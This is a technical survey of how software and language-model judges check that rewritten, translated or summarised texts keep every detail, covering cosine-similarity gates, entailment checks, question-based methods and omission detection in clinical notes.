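Frias's correction does more to improve the reputation of embeddings than their usefulness as a check. The audit concerned "gates", software that accepts a text if its cosine similarity with another text exceeds a fixed cutoff. Developers use them to decide whether an answer is correct, whether a document is redundant, or whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. A gate measures only the cosine, so it can't adjust its cutoff for how many words a faithful version would have kept. In Frias's data, the best cutoffs for pairs with high and low overlap differed by between 0.11 and 0.56.

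Frias tested five cutoffs, from 0.30 to 0.95, taken from existing software and vendors' advice, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful pairs passed and the share of faulty pairs caught. The median over all models and cutoffs was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the best result was 0.70.

One gate in actual use was meant to catch rewritten instructions that had drifted from the original, by warning when the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites with damaged meanings, and it approved all of them because the lowest similarity was 0.83. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and scored 0.96. The gate raised no false alarms on 15 faithful rewrites, but only because it approved every rewrite in the test.

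Moving that cutoff would not have helped much. Even when Frias chose it using the correct labels, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. The gate's cosine similarity performed worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", with AUROC between 0 and 0.16 on two sets of rewrites. Deleted constraints and negations scored 0.43 to 0.48, only a little worse than guessing. A test limited to negation errors would have missed the gate's most serious weaknesses.

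Using a better embedding model did not help, nor did using a model trained to judge entailment. Giving the gate the word overlap as well as the cosine, so that it could allow for the confound, produced a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of rewrites but only 0.53 on another from a separate writing session. Faithful rewrites in the second set had between 6% and 79% overlap, so the relation between wording and meaning that the gate had learned no longer held.

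How far this applies to near-copy tasks depends on how much a good output changes. Frias stresses that real inputs to these gates often resemble the careless comparison, with small reversals and thorough restatements. That is true of an assistant that freely rewrites requests, but a good grammar correction keeps nearly all the words, just as a bad one does. The 0.79 to 0.90 that the best models achieved at high overlap is therefore a fairer guide for grammar correction. Even at 0.90, a reversal outscores a paraphrase one time in ten, and a total reversal changes meaning more than a missing date does.

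The evidence is also thin. Each set had ten examples of each of the four kinds of variant, one annotator labeled them, and a single language model wrote the texts, which were mostly short software or clinical instructions. For the model that scored 0.90, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 1. The design is more convincing than the exact figures. The confound can easily mislead researchers: Frias twice accepted a headline result that the confound had produced, even while looking for it. In one of these results, restatements moved the embedding further than reversals did in all 180 comparisons, but once overlap was equal, reversals moved it further in 29 of 36.

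### When a trained metric looks at the wrong change

Another response is to train a metric on human judgements of translation errors. One such metric, xCOMET, also highlights the words it identifies as errors. *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation* (Kopanov and Atanasova, 2026) compares xCOMET with BLEU and cosine similarity on texts translated into another language and back.

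The study used 200 English passages of about 200 to 250 words, written by two language models in ten genres, from news to contracts. Four systems translated each passage into Bulgarian and back to English ten times, with other routes through Russian and Chinese. The systems were Google Translate, accessed through an unofficial program, and three small language models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger current models might do less damage, but the study is just as useful for understanding the scores.

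The table gives the results after ten trips through Bulgarian for the passages that the model Qwen 2.5 had written.

| System | BLEU | Cosine | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.656 | 0.979 | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.524 | 0.968 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.431 | 0.956 | 0.559 |
| Google Translate | 0.454 | 0.925 | 0.331 |

Google Translate kept slightly more of the original wording than GPT-5 nano but scored far lower on xCOMET. Kopanov and Atanasova call this a "surface fidelity trap". Cosine similarity ranked the systems in the same order as xCOMET, but its scores all fell between 0.925 and 0.979, so even badly garbled passages look nearly perfect. In one such passage, a system "regulating global climate" became a "global air-conditioning system".

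Overlap can still help to compare systems on average, because a system that mangles meaning in many places usually changes a lot of words too. After the first trip, the share of two-word runs in common ranked the four systems exactly as xCOMET did in the end. Overlap is much less useful for checking whether a particular message lost its date.

xCOMET had its own trouble with individual texts. Kopanov and Atanasova read 54 originals beside their translated versions. One news passage had come back almost word for word from GPT-4o mini and scored 0.012. Claude Haiku's version of the same passage had turned "underestimate" into "overestimate" and also scored 0.012. Formatting symbols, names and fragments of words had attracted most of the penalties, which swamped the one change that mattered.

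Contracts had the opposite problem. Of 13 legal passages that scored above 0.72, ten contained a substitution with legal consequences. One scored 0.817 despite replacing "affiliates" with "subsidiaries". A subsidiary is only one kind of affiliate, so the change could narrow who is protected. Another scored 0.895 despite replacing "harassment" with "violence" and dropping "including but not limited to". Language models also dropped "officers" from the list of people covered in all four versions of a liability clause that Kopanov and Atanasova checked.

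Nobody outside the study checked these readings, and Kopanov and Atanasova chose the 54 examples to cover different scores and genres, so ten out of 13 is not an estimate for contracts in general. Their reading agreed with xCOMET's ranking of the four translation systems. The metric can therefore rank systems correctly and still give a high score to a translated contract that a lawyer would reject.

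### Most differences in a transcript are harmless

Some differences don't affect meaning, so flagging every difference isn't a good fix for similarity scores that are too lenient. For example, speech transcripts are usually scored by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to a reference. It counts "us air" for "u s air" as an error, although a booking assistant might well treat the two alike.

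In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model corrects transcripts using a short file of written rules. Without the file, the model changed too much, such as turning "home is" into "home's". On financial news, 64% of its edits made a correct word wrong. With rules such as keeping the recogniser's exact words, that share fell to 35%.

Yang and colleagues also estimated that between 53% and 68% of the total error in four sets of transcripts, measured by the amount of changed wording, was harmless. They called an error harmless if the transcript's cosine similarity with the reference stayed above 0.85.

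This standard relies on cosine similarity, the score in doubt. The change from "withhold" to "administer" scored 0.96 in Frias's audit, so it would count as harmless by this standard, although the audit used a different embedding model. The true share of harmless errors is therefore probably lower. It could still be large, because variations in spelling, spacing and contractions are common in transcripts and rarely change what a speaker wants.

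Cosine was useful for an easier task, deciding which rules to keep. When Yang and colleagues used average cosine for this instead of word error rate, the finished system made slightly fewer word errors on financial news (4.16% instead of 4.35%). Averaging over many transcripts can reveal a weak signal that is too unreliable for judging one sentence. A check on a single message can't use such an average, and if it flagged every change of wording, it would also flag the correct change from "I'll pick her up" to "I'll pick you up".

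## How can a program check that each detail survived?

A score for a whole text can hide the loss of a single date, so checking the details one at a time is more direct. A program can extract values from both texts and match them, test whether each text entails the other, answer the same questions from each text and compare the answers, or break both texts into parts and compare the parts. In principle, each method can accept the faithful rewording of the hotel request and reject all four faulty versions.

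### Matching values

Value matching extracts the dates, numbers, names and other slots from both texts, converts them to a standard form and compares them. Once the program converts "both" to 2, the faithful rewording matches the hotel request in all four slots. Each faulty version has one slot missing or wrong, so its slot error rate (errors divided by slots) is 0.25, compared with 0 for the rewording.

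Without the conversion, harmless differences in format would cause many false alarms. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), GPT-4o sorted answers that did not match the expected ones. In a sample report, 13 answers differed only in format or wording, while five contained a wrong name or other detail. But conversion sometimes needs context. "4/3" means 4 March in Britain and 3 April in the United States, and "next Friday" depends on when the sender wrote it.

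A program can compare only the details it extracts. Standard software for recognising names, dates and numbers would find Leeds, 14 March and 2 in the version without the cancellation, and pass it. Extracting the verb as well solves that problem, but the right values can still end up in the wrong roles. For example, "Move the booking from 14 March to 16 March" has the same verb and dates as the reverse instruction.

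Hand-written patterns work very well on predictable text. The script that Dušek and colleagues used on restaurant descriptions matched 99.93% of slots correctly. But whoever writes the patterns has to anticipate how each detail might be worded. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, describe a text generator that expressed a video game's "poor" rating as "distasteful". They spent dozens of hours writing rules that covered video games, restaurants and several kinds of booking. Depending on the dataset, 95% to 100% of the errors the rules flagged were real.

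Published slot error rates are hard to compare because researchers disagree about added slots and how to calculate the rate, as well as about repetitions. Juraska and Walker don't count added slots, so a hotel request that gained "and book a late checkout" would still score 0. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) divides all the errors in a test set by all its slots, whereas *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) calculates a rate for each text. If one message loses its only slot and another keeps all nine, the first method gives 0.1, but averaging the two messages' rates gives 0.5.

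Some researchers report the share of slots that survived. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reports a slot accuracy of about 90% on two of its four datasets. At that accuracy, if each message had four slots, up to 40% of messages could contain an error. *Interactive ASR* (2026) instead measures the share of whole sentences whose meaning changed, which is closer to what a user of a relay service needs to know.

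Value matching also carries over any mistake in the text it treats as the source. *AVERT* (2026) describes a system that checks the slots of spoken dialogues against the audio. An earlier processing step had left 24,539 wrong slots, only 21.0% of which could be repaired from the transcript. Of the 2,506 errors the system corrected, 42.5% were missing or extra slots, which a program would miss if it compared only the slots present in both records.

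### Entailment in both directions

An entailment check replaces the patterns with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Once each version of the hotel request has become a statement of what the traveller wants, a literal reading gives these results:

| Version | Does the source entail the output? | Does the output entail the source? |
|---|---|---|
| No date | Yes | No |
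| No place | Yes | No |
| "Ten" for "two" | No | No |
| No cancellation | Yes | No |
| Faithful rewording | Yes | Yes |

Many faithfulness checks test only whether the source entails the output. *PrefixNLI* (2025), for example, scores a summary by the share of its sentences that the source entails. The request without the cancellation scores 100% on that measure. Such checks may even overlook omissions by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge of clinical notes in production use, including one not to flag omissions.

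This can reward systems for saying less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) used motor racing and weather data with complete lists of the relevant facts. On one benchmark, the frontier model whose claims were most often supported covered only 46% of those facts. Adding a coverage requirement to the score changed how the models ranked.

Testing only whether the output entails the source would not be enough either, because negations and conditions reverse which text entails the other. If "Do not cancel the rooms for 14 March" loses its date, it becomes "Do not cancel the rooms", which forbids more than the sender did. The output entails the source, but the source does not entail the output. The same happens when "Cancel the rooms if the price rises" loses its condition.

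*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) describes a program that tests entailment in both directions between a list of facts and the text generated from it. The program uses a template to turn each fact into a short sentence. To find omissions, it checks whether the generated text entails each sentence separately, which also identifies the missing fact. To find additions, it joins the sentences and checks whether they entail the text.

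In one example, the original facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that this text entailed the location, but only 0.04 that it entailed "Blue Spice is a pub", so the program reported an omission. The model gave a probability of 0.11 that the original facts entailed the text, which exposed the invented detail about children.

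The model was RoBERTa, trained to judge entailment on general English examples, with no extra training for this task. Dušek and Kasner tested the program on two datasets. On WebNLG, whose texts express facts such as a person's nationality, its results matched crowd workers' ratings a little over 75% of the time. On the restaurant descriptions, its results matched those of a hand-written script 93.3% of the time on whether a text had an error, and 91.1% of the time on the kind of error. Dušek and Kasner reread 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged the program correct in 42 of the WebNLG cases and 45 of the restaurant cases, so its true accuracy is probably higher.

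Experts annotated smaller samples, which allowed a fairer comparison with the script. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a restaurant description contained an error.

| Method | Machine-written descriptions | Human-written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written script | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| Entailment, with a template for each attribute | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| Entailment, with one general template | 83.3% | 64.0% |

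All three did worse on human writing, which is more varied. The script caught every faulty human-written description, but 22% of its warnings were wrong. The entailment method missed more than a third of the faulty ones, partly because annotators and software treated the vague value "restaurant" differently. Without that value, the method caught 97.6% of the faulty descriptions.

The check depends heavily on converting data into natural sentences. The general template produced sentences such as "The area of Blue Spice is riverside", and almost two thirds of the resulting warnings on machine-written descriptions were false. Near-copy tasks avoid part of this problem because both texts are already prose, but a program still has to turn requests into statements and split long messages into separate facts.

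Other errors involve knowledge of the world. The model rejected "cheap" as a rendering of "less than £20" and "adult-only" as a rendering of "not family-friendly". Both are reasonable descriptions of a restaurant, although in a message about a budget, "cheap" would lose the price limit.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found similar weaknesses in an entailment model. The model treated "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip" as evidence that the cold weather had come. It also gave a high score to the meaningless "Bar is at", apparently because the words matched. The first mistake matters most for relayed messages, because a model that makes it could accept "Priya has paid Tom" as a copy of "Priya expects to pay Tom".

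### Questions and answers

A program can also write questions about the source, answer them from both texts, and compare the answers. For the hotel request, it might ask what the clerk should do after confirming the rooms, how many rooms there are, where they are, and for which date. The program can answer only three of the four correctly from the version without the date. Replacing "two" with "ten" also produces one wrong answer, and the two mismatched answers show the user exactly what changed.

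*ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) developed this method for people who need to send a translation in a language they can't read. GPT-4o lists the facts in the English source, and an entailment model discards any that the source contradicts. Llama 3 70B then writes the questions. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and Llama answers each question twice, once from the source and once from that English version. The final score is the average similarity between each pair of answers.

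To test the method, Ki and colleagues took English sentences about COVID-19 with good translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. They then used GPT-4o to introduce eight kinds of change into the translations. For six of these, the table shows the word overlap between the two sets of answers, averaged over the five languages. Identical answers would score 1.

| Planted change | Overlap between answers |
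|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.815 |
| Synonym | 0.801 |
| Added words that leave the meaning intact | 0.788 |
| Added words that change the meaning | 0.785 |
| Omission | 0.708 |
| Negation or opposite | 0.496 |

Reversed meanings stand out. One Spanish translation swapped the numbers of patients with and without an underlying illness, and four of the five answers came out wrong. Omissions lowered the score much less, partly because GPT-4o removed only a word or two, so most answers stayed the same. The method also generated an average of only 3.4 questions for sentences of about 25 words, so some details probably had no question.

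Harmful additions were almost indistinguishable from harmless ones because questions written from the source can't cover something that appears only in the output. A program could find additions by also writing questions from the output, just as the entailment method tests both directions.

When a question does cover the missing detail, the answer may not reveal that anything is missing. Another Spanish translation dropped the lower figure from a statement that coronavirus genomes range from 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases. Asked for the lower limit, the model replied "31.7 kilobases" instead of saying that the text didn't give one. The mismatch with the source still exposed the error, but a user would think the translation had a wrong number rather than a missing one.

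Translating the text back into English can also repair an error before the program asks any questions. GPT-4 could still identify the planted error in the back-translation for about 87% of omissions and 90% of reversals. A check on an English message relayed in English would not have this problem.

Naturally occurring translation errors were much harder to detect. Ki and colleagues used biomedical texts translated from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, in which professional translators had marked the errors. The average overlap between answers was 0.736 for texts with only neutral issues and 0.688 for those with a critical error. This gap is far smaller than the gap between misspellings and reversals in the test with planted errors.

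Comparing answers raises the same problems as comparing texts. Even in the group with only neutral issues, fewer than half of the answer pairs matched exactly, so a program that required identical answers would raise many false alarms. Cosine similarity allows for differences in wording, but its scores barely differed between neutral cases (0.830) and critical ones (0.819). Short answers that contain a date or a number would be better suited to the conversions used in value matching.

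Ki and colleagues also simulated decisions about whether to use a translation. A statistical procedure, not users, made the decisions by dividing the scores into a high group to accept and a low group to reject. Rejection counted as correct if the translators had marked a major or critical error, and acceptance counted as correct otherwise. Decisions based on the question-based scores were correct 75.75% of the time, compared with 63.77% for xCOMET's scores and 68.85% for a measure of similarity between the source and the translation back into English.

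The 75.75% may overstate how well the method works. A simpler rule, which counted mismatched answers, made the correct decision 42.16% of the time with a threshold of one mismatch and 74.19% with a threshold of five. Since the texts averaged 3.4 questions each, a threshold of five must have led the rule to accept most translations. A system that accepted nearly everything might therefore have done almost as well as the best version of the method.

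### Comparing parts

The previous method may miss details that the model's generated questions don't cover. A program can instead convert each text into a set of parts and compare them. A common choice of part is the triple, which has a subject, a relation and an object. The hotel request might become (clerk, should confirm, two rooms), (clerk, should cancel, two rooms), (rooms, are in, Leeds) and (rooms, are for, 14 March). Dropping the cancellation removes one triple, and replacing "two" with "ten" changes two triples. Triples also record who does what to whom, so "Priya owes Tom" and "Tom owes Priya" produce different triples. Recording whether the clerk should confirm or cancel first requires an additional link between triples.

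*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses triples to check whether an assistant contradicts itself during a conversation. A language model extracts the triples from each turn, and ordinary code compares them with those from earlier turns. The code looks for a negation in only one of two triples, opposites such as "increase" and "decrease", different numbers attached to similar relations, and two values where only one can be true, such as two birthplaces.

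If an assistant says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later says that it has no effect on metabolic rate, the code reports the two conflicting triples and the rule they broke. It ignores conflicts that come from a change the user asked for, such as a new slogan or date.

Shil and Samui tested the system on six short conversations, five with planted conflicts and one with a legitimate change. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of conflicts caught with the share of warnings that are correct. The system scored 71 out of 100 for changed numbers, 77 for opposites and 89 for negations. GPT-4o, judging with access to the whole conversation, scored 47, 59 and 62. When Shil and Samui removed the system's rule for negations, its negation score fell to 41.

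The rules clearly matter, but the test favours them because Shil and Samui designed each conversation around one of the system's mechanisms. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. In ordinary text, a reversal often uses no negation word. The negation rule would miss a change from "withhold" to "administer", and the system would catch it only if someone had put the pair in the list of opposites.

Most failures came from extracting the triples. Shil and Samui report that the most common problems were facts broken into incomplete pieces and ambiguous names for the same thing. Such errors can make the result wrong even when the comparison is perfectly repeatable. If the extractor splits "the two rooms in Leeds" differently in two texts, the program may find no matching relation and never compare the numbers. If the extractor misses the date in the source, the program won't detect that the date is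 missing from the output.

The consistency score can also miss omissions. Shil and Samui include "silent forgetting", in which an assistant drops an earlier constraint without saying so, among the failures they want to detect. They say that the score captures it partially and that inspecting the stored triples recovers it fully. But the score depends on how well new items connect to earlier ones, and a turn with no new items automatically gets full marks. A reply that mentioned confirming the rooms but left out cancelling them could therefore score perfectly for both consistency and logic.

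This is sensible for conversation, where replies don't repeat every earlier fact. A near-copy task needs a stricter check that reports every source triple with no counterpart in the output. Files with a fixed format, such as calendars or accounts, are much easier to check because ordinary code can read their fields without a language model. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* uses such parsers for its test documents.

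### Changing the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) checks for a detail without extracting it from the output. It changes one fact in the source and measures whether a language model then assigns the same output a lower probability. Suppose the program changes "14 March" to "21 March" in the hotel request. The probability of a copy that still contains "14 March" should fall sharply, while that of a copy with no date should stay about the same. The program averages the effects of several such changes, and a weak average effect suggests an omission.

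The method distinguished omissions consistently with four open-weight models. It does not have to recognise every way of writing a date, but someone still has to choose which facts to test. Rewording the source can also change the score even if the meaning stays the same.

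## Can a language model notice what is missing?

All the checks described so far break a text into parts before comparing anything. A developer could skip that work by giving a language model both texts and asking whether anything is missing. Models can find one odd sentence in a very long document, but in most tests from 2025 and 2026 they were much better at finding additions to a text than deletions from it.

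### Finding the missing lines of a poem

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list exactly the deleted lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. The task requires no judgement about meaning, and a short program that compares the two texts could solve it.

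The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100, while GPT-4o had 42.0. (F1 also penalizes false reports.) No model scored above 40 on software changes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

Three of the models also had to find lines that the researchers had inserted at the same rate. On poems, all three scored about 99.5 for insertions, but for deletions Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2. The gap is probably smaller for everyday errors, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter. Such a line looks out of place in a poem even to someone who has never seen the original, whereas "ten rooms" in place of "two rooms" does not.

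Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that when neighbouring lines are deleted, a model can recite the original until it reaches a line that survives, while scattered deletions keep interrupting it. The scoring may also contribute. If a model finds every deleted line but also reports five lines that are still there, 91% of its reports are right when 50 lines are missing, but only half are right when five are missing. A relayed message usually has one missing detail or none, so a few false reports can outnumber the real losses.

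Marking each deleted line with the words "missing line" raised Claude's average score from 66.9 to 83.3, Llama's from 40.2 to 62.1 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1. Marking the gaps with a row of underscores helped less.

Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each word it processes, the model computes a "query", compares it with a "key" for every earlier word, and draws most on the words whose keys match best. A deleted line leaves no keys in the copy to match, while a placeholder supplies some. This explanation is plausible but far from proven. The placeholder also shows where each gap is, which would help even a reader that didn't use attention.

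The result suggests a simple aid for near-copy tasks, where the original is always available. An ordinary comparison program could mark each deletion, as in "Please confirm [words missing] the two rooms", so the model would only have to decide whether the missing words mattered. Fu and colleagues did not try this on messages, and a thorough rewording would produce too many markers to be useful.

### Do newer models do better?

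Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, brought only modest gains in 2025. It raised Gemini's average from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude's from 66.9 to 69.6. Reasoning models typically wrote several times as much text as the document itself.

Reasoning made more difference in a simpler exercise with later models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a short list of words and asked for all those that met a rule, such as containing a double letter. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.67 when it listed the matching words in one go and 0.93 when it judged the words one at a time. With a little reasoning, both scores were about 0.98. Chen and colleagues think reasoning lets the model apply the rule to each word in turn, which it can't do when it lists them directly.

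Most texts have no such rule. When models reviewed answer keys with planted faults, they caught extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can challenge an extra item because it is on the page, but has to think of a missing item before noticing its absence.

Current models have trouble detecting when something is missing from an image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports on nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, that were asked whether a particular part of an object was visible. On unedited images, the models were right at least 94.2% of the time. When the part had been edited out, they correctly answered "not visible" for between 39.6% and 70.1% of the images, even though the question named the missing part. Human annotators were right for 97.6%. The models may well be biased toward treating familiar objects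 as complete, and that bias need not carry over to comparing two texts.

### Omissions in clinical notes

The most detailed evidence on text comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), which examined the kind of notes that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. A comparison program is little use here because the note rewords everything and rightly leaves out much of the conversation.

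To test a judge, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They could not use clinicians' own notes as the standard because all 98 they audited differed materially from their transcripts. Instead, a language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked its list. On consultations scripted by people, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had recorded. The researchers used the lists to repair the clinicians' notes, then made copies of each repaired note, introducing a single error into each copy.

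In 298 of the resulting 500 pairs, the faulty note lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in a note. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. It rejected the rest, usually because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The researchers made eight designs by combining three two-way choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times.

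The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The table shows three of the designs, and its last two columns give the results when the judge saw one note at a time.

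| Design | Pairs, added or altered | Pairs, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter more in practice because a real service has no clean version of the same note to compare against. The second design catches the most omissions, but it also flags almost a third of the clean notes. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, two of the designs showed the same gap between added and omitted content. One flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones, so the rates depend heavily on the model. People may not have this gap, since physicians in an earlier study caught planted omissions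 and planted errors about equally often.

### Remedies that failed

The table suggests that asking about completeness, using scores and taking more votes each helped a little with the pairs, but none produced a judge usable on single notes. Changing the wording did little more. Fox and colleagues' company had a judge in production with an instruction not to flag omissions. When they deleted that instruction, paired discrimination on omissions fell from 0.518 to 0.505. An explicit instruction to report important omissions raised it to 0.556, but that version still flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

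They also let a program, GEPA, rewrite the prompts, keeping each change that improved the results. The most promising rewrite improved paired discrimination by 5.2 percentage points on the notes used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original prompt on new notes. The initial gain came from 11 pairs, eight in favour and three against, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Letting the judge reason helped more, raising one design's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on 151 pairs reserved for final tests. Reasoning also improved detection of added and altered content, so the gap between those and omissions remained.

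### Why it helps to list the facts first

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to look up. "Does the note record the patient's clindamycin allergy?" does, and the judge can answer it by searching the note for one thing. The most precise detector in the study turns the first question into many of the second kind:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
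2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and the model from step 2 takes a second look at those marked absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

When Fox and colleagues added the list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for a single score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list, reached 0.786. So the list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

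Averaging the verdicts loses much of this information. Clean notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the total. With the cutoff set to flag 2.1% of clean notes, the average flagged 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The rule in step 4 flagged 20.6% of them at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

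The second detector uses a single call. One of GEPA's early prompts had told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but with reasoning turned off, the judge had no space to do this. With reasoning turned on, it gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, so the detector could flag any note that scored lower.

On the full set of test notes, the single-call method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of clean notes, while the pipeline caught 24.6% and flagged 2.7%. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, whereas the single call returns only a number. A pipeline check costs about $0.45 per note if each consultation has one note, and a single call costs about $0.046. However, the 36.9% comes from a majority vote over three calls, so reproducing that result would cost about $0.14 per note.

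One objection is that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both begin by listing facts from the transcript. To address this, the researchers tested a cruder fact-by-fact checker that shared no prompts with the pipeline and used the judge's own model to extract the facts. It scored 0.801 on the same held-out pairs. This is good evidence that checking facts individually helps, but it doesn't show that the listed facts are the ones whose absence would matter to a clinician.

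### Which omissions still escape

Both methods caught a minority of the omissions. They did better on those the researchers graded critical, of which the single call caught 58.9% and the pipeline 39.7%. How much of the fact remained in the note mattered even more. The single call caught 53.3% of omissions that removed the fact completely, 27.9% of those that left a fragment, and 7.0% of those where the note restated the fact elsewhere. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions in that last group.

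Whether those 57 are errors is debatable, because a careful reader could still find the information. In nine out of ten such cases, though, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looked for an examination finding in the examination section would not see it, even if the assessment further down relied on it. This problem should be uncommon in short relayed messages, which rarely repeat information, but it could easily arise in a long contract that gives the same deadline in two clauses.

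The pipeline is also weak at detecting added or altered content. Its paired discrimination on such content was 0.661, below all eight of the plain designs, because an invented sentence doesn't remove anything from the list of facts. The single call scored 0.978 on the same pairs. A service that used the pipeline would need another check for inventions.

### What the detection rates mean in use

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, 150 of which have an omission. That is close to the rate in a companion audit of three commercial scribes, where reviewers verified an omission in 87 of 565 notes. The next table applies the test results to the clinic's 1,000 notes and includes the most sensitive plain judge for comparison.

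| Method | Omissions caught | Clean notes wrongly flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, yes or no, eight times | 63 | 273 | 19% |
| Single call | 55 | 53 | 51% |
| Per-fact pipeline | 37 | 23 | 62% |

An omission would turn up in 15% of notes picked at random, so the plain judge's warnings are hardly worth reading. About half of the single call's warnings are right, as are nearly two thirds of the pipeline's. A clinic could reasonably use either the single call or the pipeline to decide which notes to reread first.

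Neither the single call nor the pipeline can certify that a note is complete. The single call misses 95 of the 150 omissions, so a note it passes still has about an 11% chance of containing one, compared with 12% for the pipeline and 15% with no check. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the test had only 112 clean notes. The pipeline wrongly flagged three of them, which is consistent with about 8 to 65 false alarms in the clinic's 850 clean notes.

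The thresholds also failed to carry over to real products. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which reviewers had found nothing wrong. The single call caught 85.1% of the omissions but flagged 44.2% of the supposedly clean notes, while the pipeline caught 51.7% and flagged 22.4%. At those rates, the single call would catch 128 of the clinic's 150 omissions and wrongly flag 376 notes.

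Real notes leave out more than the repaired test notes, which explains much of the change. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the test. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be omissions that the reviewers missed. With a new threshold, the single call caught 32.2% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, but the researchers chose that threshold using the same notes, so the result is probably slightly optimistic. They did not reset the pipeline's threshold. The pipeline's warnings were still informative. It flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and for 34 of them its description matched the omission the reviewers had found.

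The researchers designed the pipeline themselves and work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. They have published the test notes, prompts and verdicts, except for material involving the vendors' notes, so others can check most of the work. The human check on the pipeline is weaker. A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict was whose, and sided with the pipeline every time.

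### Altered facts, and a result in the other direction

Checking claims one at a time also helps with altered facts. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with known answers and wrote five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many false details. In an answer about American independence, 4 July 1776 first became 5 August 1776, then the year changed too, and in the last version the colonies broke away from Spain.

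A good judge should give each version a lower score than the one before, which would produce a rank correlation of −1 between errors and scores. Six models that judged whole answers had correlations between −0.70 and −0.86, while methods that split the answers into claims and checked each one reached −0.94 to −0.96. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split up the text and a small entailment model checked the claims, so the method made a difference even with the same language model. The experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, used models that are now old, and didn't include omissions.

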